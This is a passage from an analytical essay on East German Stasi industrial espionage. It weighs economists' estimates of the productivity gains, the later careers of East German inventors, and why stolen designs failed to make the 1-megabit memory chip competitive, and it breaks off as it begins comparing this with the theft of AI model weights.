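The figure comes from a simulation in which Glitz and Meyersson set espionage to zero in all industries and ran their equations forward in three-year periods. In an average industry, losing espionage lowers log TFP by 0.027 × 1.52, or about 0.04, in each period. But industries that fall further behind also catch up faster by other means, recovering about half of their accumulated shortfall in the next period, so the shortfall levels off at about 0.08. East German companies would also have done more research of their own, which reduces the shortfall to about 0.06. In this model, a steady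 supply of secrets gives a roughly constant advantage, which would fade if the supply stopped.

According to the abstract of Glitz and Meyersson's paper as it stood by August 2017, the gap would have been "9.5% larger" without espionage. The Barcelona School of Economics (BSE) repeats this figure in its summary, *The benefits of industrial espionage*. ITIF (2020), from an American technology policy think tank, attributes to the 2017 paper the finding that East German productivity would have been 10.3 per cent lower without espionage. The table converts all these figures to the same terms, assuming that the 9.5 per cent refers to the ratio.

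| Version | Figure given | Increase in log gap | West-to-East ratio without espionage | East-to-West ratio without espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 draft | 6.3 percentage points larger | 0.061 | 6.3% higher | 5.9% lower |
| August 2017 draft | 9.5% larger | 0.091 | 9.5% higher | 8.7% lower |
| ITIF's account | 10.3% lower | 0.109 | 11.5% higher | 10.3% lower |
| Published article | 13.3% lower | 0.143 | 15.3% higher | 13.3% lower |

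The final headline figure is more than twice the first, although the regression behind it hardly changed. The effect of one standard deviation was 6.6 percentage points in Glitz and Meyersson's December 2016 draft, 6.9 in 2017 and 7.3 in the published article. BSE gives 6.9 and 9.5 side by side. Most of the increase must therefore have come from the simulation, which makes the headline figure more sensitive to modelling choices than the regression is.

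Summaries of the published figure differ. The American Economic Association writes that espionage kept East German productivity about 15 per cent higher, which is equivalent to the published figure, since 1 divided by 0.867 is 1.153. A later ITIF summary misreads the result, saying that the difference between the two economies would have been more than 13 per cent larger without espionage. The ratio of West to East German productivity would have been 15 per cent higher, which would have raised West Germany's lead from the draft's 189 per cent to about 233 per cent.

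### Which industries gained

The table below uses the industry averages in the appendix of Glitz and Meyersson. The last column is the flow of items multiplied by the average effect of 0.052. It roughly shows how much espionage narrowed the gap in three years, not counting the offsetting reactions in the simulation.

| Industry | Items per million euros of output, over three years | Average log TFP gap | Implied narrowing |
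|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, electronics, office machines | 5.34 | 2.12 | 0.28 |
| Rubber and plastics | 2.97 | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| Furniture, jewellery, musical instruments | 2.94 | 2.75 | 0.15 |
| Woodworking | 2.21 | 2.17 | 0.12 |
| Chemicals | 2.21 | 2.05 | 0.11 |
| Leather products | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| Textiles and clothing | 1.36 | 2.08 | 0.07 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.21 | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| Metalworking | 1.17 | 2.53 | 0.06 |
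| Glass and ceramics | 0.83 | 1.81 | 0.04 |
| Paper, printing, publishing | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Machine building | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.03 |
| Energy and water supply | 0.26 | −0.50 | 0.01 |
| Coking and petroleum | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Food and tobacco | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Mining | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Electronics ranks far ahead because it received so much. Machine building also received many items but ranks near the bottom because it was a very large industry. Furniture and woodworking rank surprisingly high, which may partly be due to how the study matched items to industries. The German keyword "Muster", which had 3,034 entries, can mean either "pattern" or "sample". Glitz and Meyersson translated it as "pattern" and assigned it to more than one industry, but some of the entries may have been samples of equipment from other industries. The matching also missed some items. One on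 a bucket-wheel excavator for open-pit mines counted for no industry because Glitz and Meyersson had not linked any of its keywords to one of the sixteen.

In their draft, Glitz and Meyersson also tried other ways of matching items to industries, with mixed results. When they divided each item among industries in proportion to its keywords, the effect strengthened from −0.049 to −0.086. When they trained a program to sort the items by all their keywords, the effect was −0.046, but the program put only 71 per cent of the test items in the right industry. The effect was −0.043 without electronics, so it does not come only from the HVA's favourite industry.

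The draft's simulation indicates that espionage considerably slowed the decline of East German electronics relative to West Germany but did not reverse it. The log gap between West and East German productivity in electronics widened from 1.56 in 1972 to 1.64 in 1989, while the gap for industry as a whole narrowed from 1.13 to 1.06. Without espionage, the electronics gap would have reached 1.89. West Germany's lead would then have been 562 per cent instead of 416 per cent, and the ratio of West to East German productivity about 28 per cent higher.

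The simulation applies the same effect per item to every industry, although the draft also contains evidence that the effect varied. Glitz and Meyersson divided the observations into four groups by the size of the gap at the start of each period. The effect was −0.388 in the group where East Germany was closest to the West, −0.128 in the second, −0.065 in the third and −0.032 in the last, where it was indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that engineers who were nearly level with the West were better able to use what they received, an idea known as absorptive capacity. If electronics engineers were too far behind to use much of the material, their industry would have gained less than the simulation implies.

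The pattern also differs from an earlier finding that ordinary research raised productivity more in industries far from the technological frontier. The effect of espionage did not clearly depend on how far an industry lagged behind West Germany in imports, so espionage seems to have been about as useful where East Germany could buy foreign goods as where it could not.

The total gains may have been similar in the industries with the smallest and widest gaps, even though the estimated effect per item was twelve times as large in the former. Industries with the smallest gaps, such as food, mining, and coking and petroleum, received only about 0.2 items per million euros, which at −0.388 each narrows the gap by about 0.08. Furniture, jewellery and musical instruments had the widest gap and received 2.9 items per million euros, which at −0.032 each narrows it by about 0.09. The large estimate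 for the first group is based on very small variations, because the flow of items in food or mining hardly changed from year to year.

### A few valuable items

From 1980, the Stasi systematically graded material on a five-point scale. About 40 per cent of the items in the study had a grade. Of the graded items, two thirds were "average value", 24 per cent were "valuable" and only 2.8 per cent were "very valuable". Items graded "very valuable" made up about one in ninety of all items in the study.

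Glitz and Meyersson estimated a separate effect for each grade of item. The estimate for "very valuable" items was −4.0, about eighty times the average effect of −0.049 per item. The estimates for "valuable" and "average" items, which made up most of the graded material, were indistinguishable from zero. There were about 0.017 "very valuable" items per million euros in three years, so their total effect comes to about 0.07. Applying the average effect to all items gives roughly the same total, so the "very valuable" items, the best one per cent, could account for practically the whole gain.

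The evaluators probably did not base their grades on later success. In the last years, when the database recorded both arrival and grading dates, they usually graded an item about four months after it arrived, too early to see results in a factory.

Two other results are harder to explain. Items of "low value" were also associated with a narrower gap (−1.3), and items that the evaluators had marked as not assessed were associated with a wider one (+1.3). Because so many items had no grade, Glitz and Meyersson gave each ungraded item the average grade of the informant who had delivered it. The effect of "low value" items then shrank to −0.3 but became statistically stronger, and the effect of "very valuable" items was still −3.6.

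The evaluators may sometimes have dismissed material that a factory found useful, such as a routine manual for a machine it already had. Sixteen industries may also be too few to separate the effects of seven categories of items. The second explanation would cast some doubt on the result for "very valuable" items too, although that result is much larger and appears in every version.

If the result is right, the number of items the HVA acquired is a poor measure of their value. One good source could provide a great deal, while doubling the number of deliveries might add nothing. The complete weights of an AI model would count as a single item.

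### Costs and benefits

In their draft, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that espionage added about 4.6 billion euros to industrial output in 1988, or 7.3 billion West German marks at the time. The American Economic Association's figure for the published article is roughly 10 billion euros a year, which is consistent with the article's larger estimated effect.

The costs are much less certain. Werner Großmann, the last head of the HVA, told a parliamentary committee in the 1990s that its annual operating budget had been about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. At the unofficial exchange rate of 4.4 to 1, the total comes to about 17.5 million West German marks. The benefit estimated in the draft is more than 400 times that amount. ITIF's account gives a return of over 500 to 1.

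Such a ratio does not show the return on a mark spent on spying. Großmann's figure covers the operations of the whole HVA, including political espionage, which inflates the cost. But it probably leaves out most salaries, and it excludes what other organisations paid for smuggled machines and what factories spent on using the material. Those missing costs could be many times larger than the operating budget.

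The Stasi's own estimate of the benefit was also far lower. Horst Vogel, who headed the Sector for Science and Technology for many years, put it at about 300 million East German marks a year in the 1970s and more than 1.5 billion at the end of the 1980s. The draft's estimate is almost five times the later figure if an East German mark is valued the same as a West German one, and about twenty times at the unofficial exchange rate. The estimates may measure different things, since the Stasi could have counted only direct savings and missed later improvements in production. Still, an intelligence service has good reason to exaggerate its usefulness, so it is odd that the economists' figure is higher. Espionage could have paid for itself many times over even at the Stasi's figure, but the huge returns in some summaries depend on a cost estimate that leaves too much out and a benefit estimate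 that more than doubled between drafts.

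## What the espionage did for East German inventors

After 1990, most of the organisations that had employed East German inventors closed or were privatised. Their former staff had to look for work alongside people who had always had access to Western technology. If the stolen material had taught them something that Western employers valued, inventors in the fields the HVA supplied best should have found it easier to continue as inventors. Hünermund and Hipp tested this with the patent records of 25,218 inventors active in East Germany in 1989 and 1990. They found a small advantage in the heavily supplied fields, but the evidence that espionage caused it is weak.

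### East German patents

A West German patent let its owner stop others from using an invention. The GDR also granted such patents, called exclusive patents, but mainly to foreign applicants and for a few key technologies. Employees of state enterprises had to apply for an "economic patent", which gave the rights to the state. Other state enterprises could use the invention after notifying the patent office. The inventor received a single payment of up to two months' salary, depending on the invention's economic value.

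The GDR's formal standards for novelty were similar to Western ones. But an economic patent took effect without an examination, while an exclusive patent had to pass one (Dorner, Harhoff and colleagues, 2016, *Social Ties for Labor Market Access*). In 1989 the GDR registered about 4 patents per 10,000 people, compared with 2.75 in West Germany. *Shades of a Socialist Legacy?* (Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich, 2023) estimates that under West German procedures the East German figure would have been only 0.60. It bases this on the share of patents also registered abroad, which was 3 per cent in the GDR and 30 per cent in West Germany. The adjustment is crude, because East German enterprises were short of the Western currency they needed for foreign applications. Even so, many people who counted as inventors in the GDR probably had inventions that a Western company would not have paid to patent.

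### Who went on inventing

Hünermund and Hipp looked for the same people in patents filed in reunified Germany up to 2000. They required an exact match of first and last names, then awarded points for working in the same technology class and for appearing in the West German records by 1993. Rare names and rare classes earned more points. This method misses people who changed their name, and often those who changed their field. It can also match an East German to a West German with the same name.

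Only 6.7 per cent of the inventors, or about 1,700 people, continued to patent. Of these, 27 per cent did so from an address in West Germany. Large West German companies such as Bosch, Siemens and BASF were among the main applicants. Almost two thirds of the academic inventors who continued had moved to the private sector.

Hünermund and Hipp consider 6.7 per cent low because, during the 1980s, the chance that an East German inventor would still be active stayed above 15 per cent even eight years after his last patent. They conclude that reunified Germany did not make full use of these people. However, part of the drop must be due to the change of patent system. An engineer who had earned a patent and a bonus every other year for routine improvements might have done the same work for a Western employer without appearing in the patent records.

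Employment records support this. Dorner and colleagues traced 21,935 people who had patented in the GDR between 1980 and 1990, and found that 23.3 per cent took jobs in West Germany. More than half of them had moved by the end of 1992. In Hünermund and Hipp's data, fewer than 2 per cent of all the inventors patented from a West German address. The two samples cover different people and years, but the gap is so large that most inventors who went west must have worked there without patenting.

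The most successful inventors were more likely to leave. Dorner and colleagues counted an inventor as a "star" if another patent had cited his work before 1990, and 12 per cent qualified. Stars who moved by 1994 earned an average of 93.40 euros a day in their first western job, compared with 88.80 euros for the others. These figures exclude anyone who had not found a job covered by social insurance by the end of 1994, so they are little help in judging how the worst-off inventors fared.

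### How the study measured exposure to espionage

No surviving list shows which engineers read which stolen documents. Hünermund and Hipp therefore took the number of items the HVA received on each industry at the end of the 1980s and divided it by the industry's output. They then used a standard table linking industries to patent classes to give each inventor the value for his class.

The study compares fields that the HVA supplied well with fields that it supplied badly, so it cannot compare inventors who saw stolen material with inventors who did not. An optical engineer at Carl Zeiss Jena, which had a Stasi office on the premises, would have the same measured exposure as one at a company that never received a stolen drawing, provided that they patented in the same class.

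The conversion gave exposure values for 20,746 inventors, ranging from 0.01 to 5.03 with a standard deviation of 1.25. One additional unit of exposure raised the probability of continuing to patent by 0.005, so an increase of one standard deviation raised it by about 0.6 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the average of 6.7 per cent. Among a thousand inventors, about 73 would continue instead of 67. The difference between the least and the most exposed fields would be about 25 per thousand. Exposure is nearly useless for predicting whether a particular inventor continued, since its simple correlation with continuing is 0.02.

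Hünermund and Hipp found a much larger effect of local politics. They measured support for the old regime by the vote for the ruling party's successor, the PDS, in the free election of March 1990. Where the PDS share was one standard deviation (6.3 percentage points) higher, inventors were about 3 percentage points less likely to continue patenting, a relative fall of 45 per cent. They suggest that people in such places kept to a small circle of family and friends, and so had fewer outside contacts to bring them new knowledge and jobs.

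The larger figure in that comparison is also uncertain. The simple correlation between the local PDS vote and continuing to patent is zero. The effect appears only when Hünermund and Hipp use access to West German television as an instrument for that vote. Viewers around Dresden and Greifswald could not receive it, and the PDS did worse there. The estimate therefore depends on how inventors in those two regions fared compared with inventors elsewhere. Dresden was a centre of the East German computer industry, and Fritsch and colleagues name it as one of the few highly innovative places in East Germany after reunification. Its inventors may have kept patenting because there was work for them nearby. The effect became stronger when Hünermund and Hipp controlled for income per head after reunification, but they had income figures only for whole federal states, which are too coarse to isolate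 Dresden.

### Whether espionage caused the difference

The estimate of 0.005 may be less precise than its reported standard errors suggest. According to those errors, a result this far from zero would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. But this calculation treats the 20,746 inventors as independent, although exposure varies only between fields and the underlying espionage data distinguish just sixteen industries. If West German chemical companies were hiring in 1991, the prospects of thousands of East German chemists improved together. In their main results, Hünermund and Hipp do not cluster the standard errors by field, which is the usual way to allow for such shared luck.

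As a rough calculation, suppose the share of inventors who continued differed between industries by a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to espionage. With about 1,300 inventors per industry, the correct standard error would be nearly four times the reported one. The estimate would then be less than one standard error from zero, which is consistent with no effect.

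Hünermund and Hipp also use both of Glitz and Meyersson's instruments, one based on informants already active in 1970 and the other on informants who stopped reporting. In Glitz and Meyersson's productivity study, the flow of secrets fell when informants left, as one would expect, but Hünermund and Hipp find that fields with more departures received more secrets.

Hünermund and Hipp attribute the reversal to a difference in method. Glitz and Meyersson compared each industry with its own average over the years, so a year in which an industry lost unusually many informants showed up as a drop in deliveries. Hünermund and Hipp compare different fields at a single time. Fields where the HVA had many informants lost many of them, but still received more material than fields where it had few.

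This explains the sign, but it also removes most of the instrument's value, which lay in accidental interruptions to the flow. Across fields, the number of departures mainly reflects how many informants the HVA had placed there. Its correlation with exposure is 0.96, and that of the instrument based on the informants of 1970 is 0.94, so both almost measure the HVA's interest in a field a second time. If the HVA favoured fields that had good prospects anyway, neither instrument corrects for it.

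Hünermund and Hipp find that the result holds when they control for the number of East German patents in an inventor's class, which addresses the worry that large fields had more departures. It also holds when they use records going back to 1980 to control for the length of an inventor's career and his earlier output. Inventors in more exposed fields also filed more patents after reunification. The relationship is somewhat less certain with one of the two instruments when they give more weight to patents that others cited.

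They also calculated that an unmeasured influence equally related to the instrument and the outcome would have to explain about 2.3 per cent of the remaining variation in each to reduce the estimate to zero. An inventor's sex and whether he worked in academia, two of the most important known influences, explain at most 0.25 per cent. But these are characteristics of individuals and differ little between fields. Demand for a technology after 1990 applies to a whole field, as the instruments do, so it could be much more closely related to them. By the same formula, an influence that explained half of the variation in an instrument would need to explain only about 0.05 per cent of the variation in who continued to reduce the estimate to zero.

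Demand certainly differed between fields. Koenig & Bauer, which makes printing presses, was one of the leading employers of East German inventors after 1990, and printing was among the classes whose share of patents grew most. *Innovation and Regional Development* (Önder, Schweitzer and Tcaci 2024) found that West German counties made more use of East German know-how after 1990 if they were already working on technologies that complemented it. Dorner and colleagues tested one form of demand and found that regions whose patents had often cited East German ones did not attract significantly more inventors. But they compared regions, so their result doesn't show whether companies wanted chemists more than machine-tool engineers.

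On the most cautious reading, inventors in heavily targeted fields did slightly better, perhaps partly because of what they learned from stolen technology. Better equipment, better training or more vacancies in those fields could also explain why they did better.

### Which technologies lasted

Hünermund and Hipp measure whether a person's name reappeared on a patent after East Germany collapsed, not whether a field made technical progress while the HVA was supplying it. A field could have advanced a great deal during the espionage and then lost its inventors because Western companies had no use for them. Engineers could also have found good jobs in the West even if their field had made no progress.

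The summary of an earlier version, which Hünermund and Hipp presented at a conference in 2024, could cause this confusion. It describes the successful inventors as working in fields "closer to the Western technological frontier", but East German electronics, the field the HVA supplied most heavily, was far behind the West. The 2025 version more accurately describes the inventors' fields as ones where espionage gave access to Western knowledge.

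The mix of technologies that East German inventors patented also changed after reunification. The share of organic polymers, which include plastics and synthetic fibres, rose by 3.4 percentage points, other organic chemistry by 1.5 and measuring and testing by 1.3. The share of machine tools fell by 1.3 points and computing by 0.6. The HVA had supplied chemistry well, so the rise in chemistry fits the idea that espionage helped, but the fall in computing, which was part of the electronics industry, does not. The total number of patents was also much smaller after reunification, so a technology's share could have risen only because others shrank faster.

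The total fell sharply. In 1991, the first year in which both parts of the country were under the same patent law, East Germans filed 0.31 patents per 10,000 people, 14.5 per cent of the West German rate of 2.14, according to Fritsch and colleagues. Patenting later grew in both parts, but faster in the West, and the gap widened from about 1.8 patents per 10,000 people in 1991 to 4.3 in 2014.

The East did worst in fields where both East and West Germany had specialised. Fritsch and colleagues sorted technology classes by whether East Germany, West Germany or both had specialised in them in 1991. Classes where both had specialised accounted for more than 90 per cent of East German patents that year and 65 per cent a year later, though some of this drop may be a statistical effect of using a single year with few patents to define the groups. In these shared fields, the East fell further and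 further behind over the next two decades. It also fell behind in fields where only the West had specialised. The gap did not widen significantly in the niches where only the East had specialised, which accounted for about 8.5 per cent of its patents in 1991. *The long-lasting impact of historical shocks on innovation activity* (Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich, 2025), the published version of the study, also stresses the losses in the shared fields.

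Copying the West may have contributed to this overlap. Michael Wyrwich argues in Science|Business' *Investment alone cannot shrug off effect of communist years on innovation* (2024) that the GDR measured itself against West Germany and tried to catch up in the same technologies without developing its own focus. Once the border opened, much of what it had built was obsolete. Espionage was only one cause of the overlap, since the two parts of Germany shared an industrial history before the war and would have had similar specialities anyway.

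Such an overlap could help an inventor and still harm East German industry. An engineer who had spent ten years studying Siemens designs had knowledge that Siemens could use, but a factory making an older version of a Siemens product had to compete with Siemens. Önder and colleagues find that West German patents drew on East German know-how after 1990 mainly because East German inventors had moved west. Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich report in *Historical Legacies of Regional Innovation Activity* that the innovation that remained in the East was concentrated in a few places with a long inventive tradition. Jena, one of the most innovative places in the East after reunification, had both that tradition and unusually close help from the Stasi, so we cannot tell from its later success how much each contributed.

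## Why stolen chip technology did not close the gap in electronics

Electronics accounted for about two thirds of the stolen items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry. Yet East German electronics was further behind West Germany in 1989 than in 1972, and their simulation suggests that espionage only kept the gap from growing even wider. The country's most ambitious attempt to catch up was the 1-megabit memory chip. East German engineers produced a working one, but their factories could not mass-produce it at an acceptable cost.

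### The 1-megabit chip

A memory chip stores data as electric charges in a grid of tiny cells. A one-megabit chip has about a million cells, enough to store roughly 35 typewritten pages. Each new generation held four times as much as the one before, so manufacturers had to make ever smaller structures on the silicon.

In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that East German microelectronics was up to nine years behind the world leaders, according to Marotz (2021), writing for the DDR Museum. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena became central to the effort to catch up because chip makers use precision optics to project circuit patterns onto silicon, a process called lithography. The Politburo decided on 11 February 1986 to develop a 1-megabit chip, according to the German newspaper Jungle World. A Zeiss research centre in Dresden took on the work.

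*Kadersicherung im Kombinat VEB Carl Zeiss Jena* (Buthmann, 1997), a study of the Stasi's influence on the chip programme, reports that Toshiba had mastered the technology by the end of 1985 and began mass production in 1986. Toshiba was therefore already producing what Biermann, the head of Zeiss, asked for in his numbered request of November 1986.

The deliveries that Glitz and Meyersson describe came a year and a half later. On 27 May 1988 a source code-named "Zelter" supplied information on making highly integrated circuits, and on 22 June a sample memory chip. On 3 September another source, "Joker", obtained the technology for the 1-megabit chip. Nine days later, Biermann presented the East German leader, Erich Honecker, with a first sample of the country's own chip, the U61000.

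A chip takes weeks to process, so Joker's September delivery can have contributed little or nothing to that sample. The Dresden engineers must have relied on earlier material, their own work, or both. According to Zatlin, the smuggler Ronneberger also acquired chip designs from Toshiba. Joker's delivery could still have helped with the next task, production.

Honecker may not have received the original chip. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, a few employees swapped it for a similar one shortly before the ceremony, and one of the employees still has the original.

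Pilot production began in 1989. That August, the State Planning Commission reported that the chip had moved into production, and someone, probably the responsible Stasi officer, put a red question mark beside the claim. The table gives the dates from a more candid account in an internal party paper of autumn 1989, as Buthmann reproduces them, with the lag in mass production added.

| Memory chip | First East German sample | East German mass production | Mass production abroad | Lag in years |
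|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 kilobits | 1981 | 1988 | 1979–80 | 8–9 |
| 256 kilobits | 1987 | 1990 (planned) | 1983 | 7 |
| 1 megabit | 1988 | 1992 (planned) | 1986–87 | 5–6 |
| 4 megabits | 1991 (planned) | 1994–95 (planned) | 1989–90 | about 5 |

In the table, the lag shrinks only in the rows where mass production was still planned. The last generation that East Germany had actually put into mass production was eight or nine years late, about the same lag that the 1977 warning had described. *Innovation Under Central Planning*, a master's dissertation (Frieling, 2021), puts the 1-megabit chip six years behind the West. That is roughly right for the planned mass production, but the sample came only about three years after Toshiba had mastered the technology.

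East Germany did even worse on cost than on timing. In July 1985 a South Korean manufacturer offered 64-kilobit chips for the equivalent of 2.70 to 3.20 East German marks each, when the East German price was 5.50 to 6.50 marks. The Koreans were also willing to print an East German maker's name on them. Zatlin quotes an East German negotiator admitting that the deal was meant to "save face before the Politburo". By 1989 a 256-kilobit chip cost 534 marks to make in East Germany and 17 marks on the world market, according to Eurozine's *Sudden entrepreneurs*. Marotz estimates that the 1-megabit chip, which the Dresden centre made only in small quantities, would have cost a hundred times as much as its Western counterpart.

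The East German disadvantage therefore grew from about two to one to 31 to one, and then to a hundred to one. These ratios are rough, because they depend on the currency conversion and because a chip is always expensive when production starts. But they fit the productivity figures, which compare output with the resources used. The party leadership put the cost of the microelectronics programme at 14 billion marks, and the resulting chips were worth very little at Western prices.

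### What a design leaves out

Chip factories make many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Some of the chips fail because of a speck of dust, an impurity or a slightly misplaced line. The yield is the share that work, and the cost of a working chip is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working chips on it.

In the simplest model, defects fall at random and the yield, or share of chips that work, is e^(−A·D), where A is the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If a chip measures half a square centimetre, 61 per cent of the chips work with one defect per square centimetre. With eight, fewer than 2 per cent work, and each working chip costs 33 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show how two factories with the same design could end up with costs as far apart as the East German and Western ones. Reducing D takes clean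 rooms, pure materials, precise machines and experienced staff, which a stolen design does not provide.

East Germany was short of all these things long before the 1-megabit chip. In 1957 a leading electronics researcher reported that the factory at Teltow was making transistors by hand. The factory lacked germanium, the raw material, and some of its machines stood outdoors under covers because the new buildings had no roofs. In 1983 Heinz Wedler, who ran the microelectronics combine in Erfurt, wrote in a confidential paper that neither the equipment nor production discipline was yet good enough for internationally competitive yields and costs. The Eastern Bloc's joint council for developing special machinery and high-purity materials did not meet until December 1981.

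Jungle World reports that in East Germany, Zeiss and a Dresden company, Elektromat, developed and built electron-beam writers, coating plants, ion-beam etchers and lithography equipment. But the worst step in a production line limits what the line can produce, and Buthmann points out that success with individual machines did not guarantee that the whole process would work, let alone make money. An engineer with Toshiba's process documents would also have had to adapt the settings to different machines by trial and error, without help from Toshiba.

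Siemens was rich, had free access to Western equipment, and could ask Toshiba for help with the 1-megabit technology it had licensed. It still reached mass production only in 1988, about two years after Toshiba. East Germany planned to be five or six years behind, and might not have managed even that. Better documents could hardly have made up the difference. In the AI comparison, the chip documents were closer to a training recipe than to a set of weights, because the recipient still had to carry out the process successfully.

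### Too late and too small

In July 1989, while the Dresden centre was making its 1-megabit chips in small numbers, IBM was producing 4-megabit chips at a new plant in Sindelfingen, West Germany. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the plant used wafers 200 millimetres across, which hold more chips and so lower the cost of each. IBM also showed samples of a 16-megabit chip that year.

Buthmann cites the rule of thumb that chip complexity doubles about every 18 months while costs halve, and concludes that at such a pace even imitation comes too late. Costs would halve four times in six years, so a factory that copied a process perfectly but started six years late would face a price one sixteenth of the original. Delay mattered less with the IBM 360, because a copy was still useful as long as customers wanted to run IBM's software, whereas memory chips compete almost entirely on capacity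 and price.

The small scale of production made this worse. East Germany tried to make 40 to 60 per cent of the world's range of chips, which Gerhard Schürer, head of the State Planning Commission, called "commercial madness". Its share of world electronics production fell from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent during the 1980s, according to Eurozine. A producer that makes many kinds of chips in small numbers spreads the cost of each design and machine over very few chips, and gets little practice at raising the yield of any of them.

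Exports might have brought the production volume the industry needed, but Western buyers had cheaper chips, and Frieling names the easily recognised copying as an obstacle to sales. The industry had to rely on the Eastern Bloc, whose protected markets kept it alive and, until 1990, hid how uncompetitive it was.

### Planning and secrecy

Causes unrelated to espionage also held back East German electronics. Planners gave thin-film circuits priority over transistors, although nobody abroad considered thin-film circuits promising and Werner Hartmann, the country's leading microelectronics researcher, objected strongly. The Stasi later suspected Hartmann of sabotage without any basis, and he lost his position. More generally, Frieling adds, managers were judged on their production quotas, so they had little reason to risk a new technique that might disrupt output for months.

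Zeiss was also supposed to build weapons. A Politburo decision of May 1983 listed 42 military projects for the company, the largest of them a seeker head for anti-ship missiles. Almost a quarter of its research and development staff already worked on military projects. The missile project was to cost billions, and the Politburo cancelled it in January 1987.

Biermann ran the company by intimidation. A senior employee told the Stasi in 1987 that people kept quiet despite overwhelming evidence, because anyone who expressed doubt about a decision, or merely seemed to, faced drastic consequences. The following year a research manager asked whether it was right to pursue microelectronics at any price when "we can't sell these things" in the West. The Stasi therefore knew a good deal about what was going wrong, but it still passed on congratulations for the prototype.

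Secrecy is harder to classify, because espionage was one of the reasons for it. Zeiss had to conceal both its weapons work and its embargoed equipment, and Buthmann describes how the Stasi extended military secrecy rules to civilian production. The Stasi also influenced who got which job and tried to organise work so that it could trace faulty products to individuals. Such control must have suited a chip line poorly, because most of the early output fails and engineers learn by comparing failures. East German engineers had been covertly copying foreign chips since 1967, and according to Frieling the resulting secrecy kept knowledge from moving between teams, especially those in different institutions. A stolen document might therefore reach one laboratory but not another that needed it.

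No surviving figures show exactly how much each cause contributed to the gap. The Siemens comparison suggests that any follower would have faced some delay. The cost figures suggest that manufacturing was the largest obstacle, since the engineers could make sample chips but could not produce them cheaply. Planners then multiplied the cost by demanding dozens of products from an industry that had trouble making one.

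### Fewer patents where more secrets arrived

Stolen knowledge may also have replaced East German research instead of adding to it, an effect called crowding out. Glitz and Meyersson tested for this by relating the information the HVA delivered on an industry over three years to the industry's patent applications over the next three, using controls similar to those in their main equation.

In their 2017 draft, the coefficient relating patent applications to stolen items, both measured per million euros of output, is −0.115, or about one fewer application for every nine items stolen. If there were no effect, a result this strong would occur about 7 per cent of the time, as estimated by the bootstrap. In the published version, the coefficient is −0.144, or about one fewer application for every seven items, and that chance is 5 per cent. The estimate based on the informants of 1970 is larger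 still, at −0.236, and statistically significant. The estimate based on departing informants is −0.620 but very uncertain.

West German patenting shows no such relationship (−0.001). This makes it less likely that the HVA happened to target technologies in which inventors everywhere were running out of ideas.

The Stasi regarded the same effect as a benefit. It estimated internally that espionage had saved about 75 million East German marks in research spending, a figure Glitz and Meyersson take from the historian Kristie Macrakis. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 14 billion marks that went into microelectronics. If the estimate is roughly right, the savings were trivial compared with the cost of trying to use the stolen technology.

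Patents may have fallen by more than research did. An engineer moved from inventing circuits to copying them will file fewer patents, since a copy is not new, but he may work just as hard and learn just as much. A company with stolen technology also has a reason not to publish its work in patents.

Glitz and Meyersson defend patents as a measure of research by showing a correlation of 0.976 between the number of applications and the number of graduates in research. Much of this correlation could arise because large industries had more of both. It does not establish that an industry's research shrank whenever its patenting did.

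The economic value of the missing patents is doubtful too. Frieling reports that only about 20 per cent of East German patents were ever used, compared with around half in most countries, and finds no statistically significant link between patenting and later productivity growth in sixteen sectors from 1950 to 1989. In the draft by Glitz and Meyersson, the estimated effect of patents on East German productivity (0.058) is also indistinguishable from zero. Their simulation still uses this estimate to calculate that crowding out cancelled about a quarter of the direct gain from espionage. The true share could be close to zero, or it could be larger than a quarter if the research that suffered most was of a kind that patents do not record.

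### Macrakis's verdict and the economists' reply

Glitz and Meyersson report Macrakis's judgement that the programme ultimately failed because high-technology espionage requires secrecy while good science requires openness, and because East Germany put ever more resources into stealing technology rather than creating it. In a *Science* article excerpted by OODA Loop, she acknowledged early successes such as the IBM 360 and the "reinvention" of polyurethane, but called the computing effort a "fiasco". In her account, the approach stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s, when advanced computing required far more spies and embargoed goods than before, and easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research.

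Zatlin agrees that economic spies' efforts were largely wasted because industry could not use what they smuggled in. He also cites Macrakis's finding that Stasi officers knew that narrowing the technological gap was an illusion. Markus Wolf, the HVA's former head, claimed however that its work had given a "powerful stimulus" to the economy, but he was not a neutral judge.

The economists Glitz and Meyersson reply that Macrakis looked at too small a part of the programme. They argue that it was a success, judged by the productivity gains from all the deliveries to all industries. They also note that in May 1989 *The New York Times* still described East Germany as "the Communist world's high-technology leader". Their estimate does not depend on electronics, where Macrakis's criticism is strongest and where East Germany may have been too far behind to use much of what it got.

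The two accounts are compatible on these points. A polyester plant could gain from a better process while the chip programme was costing billions. Meyersson concedes a good part of Macrakis's argument when he says in the same *Science* article that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

Macrakis and the economists do disagree about harm to East German science as a whole, but the regression provides little evidence for either side because it compares industries with one another and with their own past. If secrecy damaged all East German research in the same years, the regression would remove the damage from the estimate as a common shock. If it damaged electronics permanently, the constant for that industry would absorb the damage. The harm Macrakis describes could therefore be large without appearing in the economists' result. Her archives and interviews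 can show that secrecy obstructed a laboratory, but not how productive the laboratory would have been without the stolen material.

The economists also take the government's plans as given. They estimate how much less productive industry would have been without the deliveries, but do not consider whether the leadership would have attempted a 1-megabit chip without expecting help from the spies. Buthmann notes that the electronics boom deprived optics and machine building, where East Germany had real strengths, of resources. If the prospect of stolen designs encouraged the leadership to favour electronics, part of the 14 billion marks should count as a cost of the espionage programme, but neither the Stasi's accounts nor the productivity estimates include it.

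## Stealing model weights

East Germany could obtain a chip design, but it could not manufacture the chip cheaply. A thief who copies an AI model's weights has nothing to manufacture. The developer has already paid for the training and discarded the failed versions, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

### What the weights give and what they leave out

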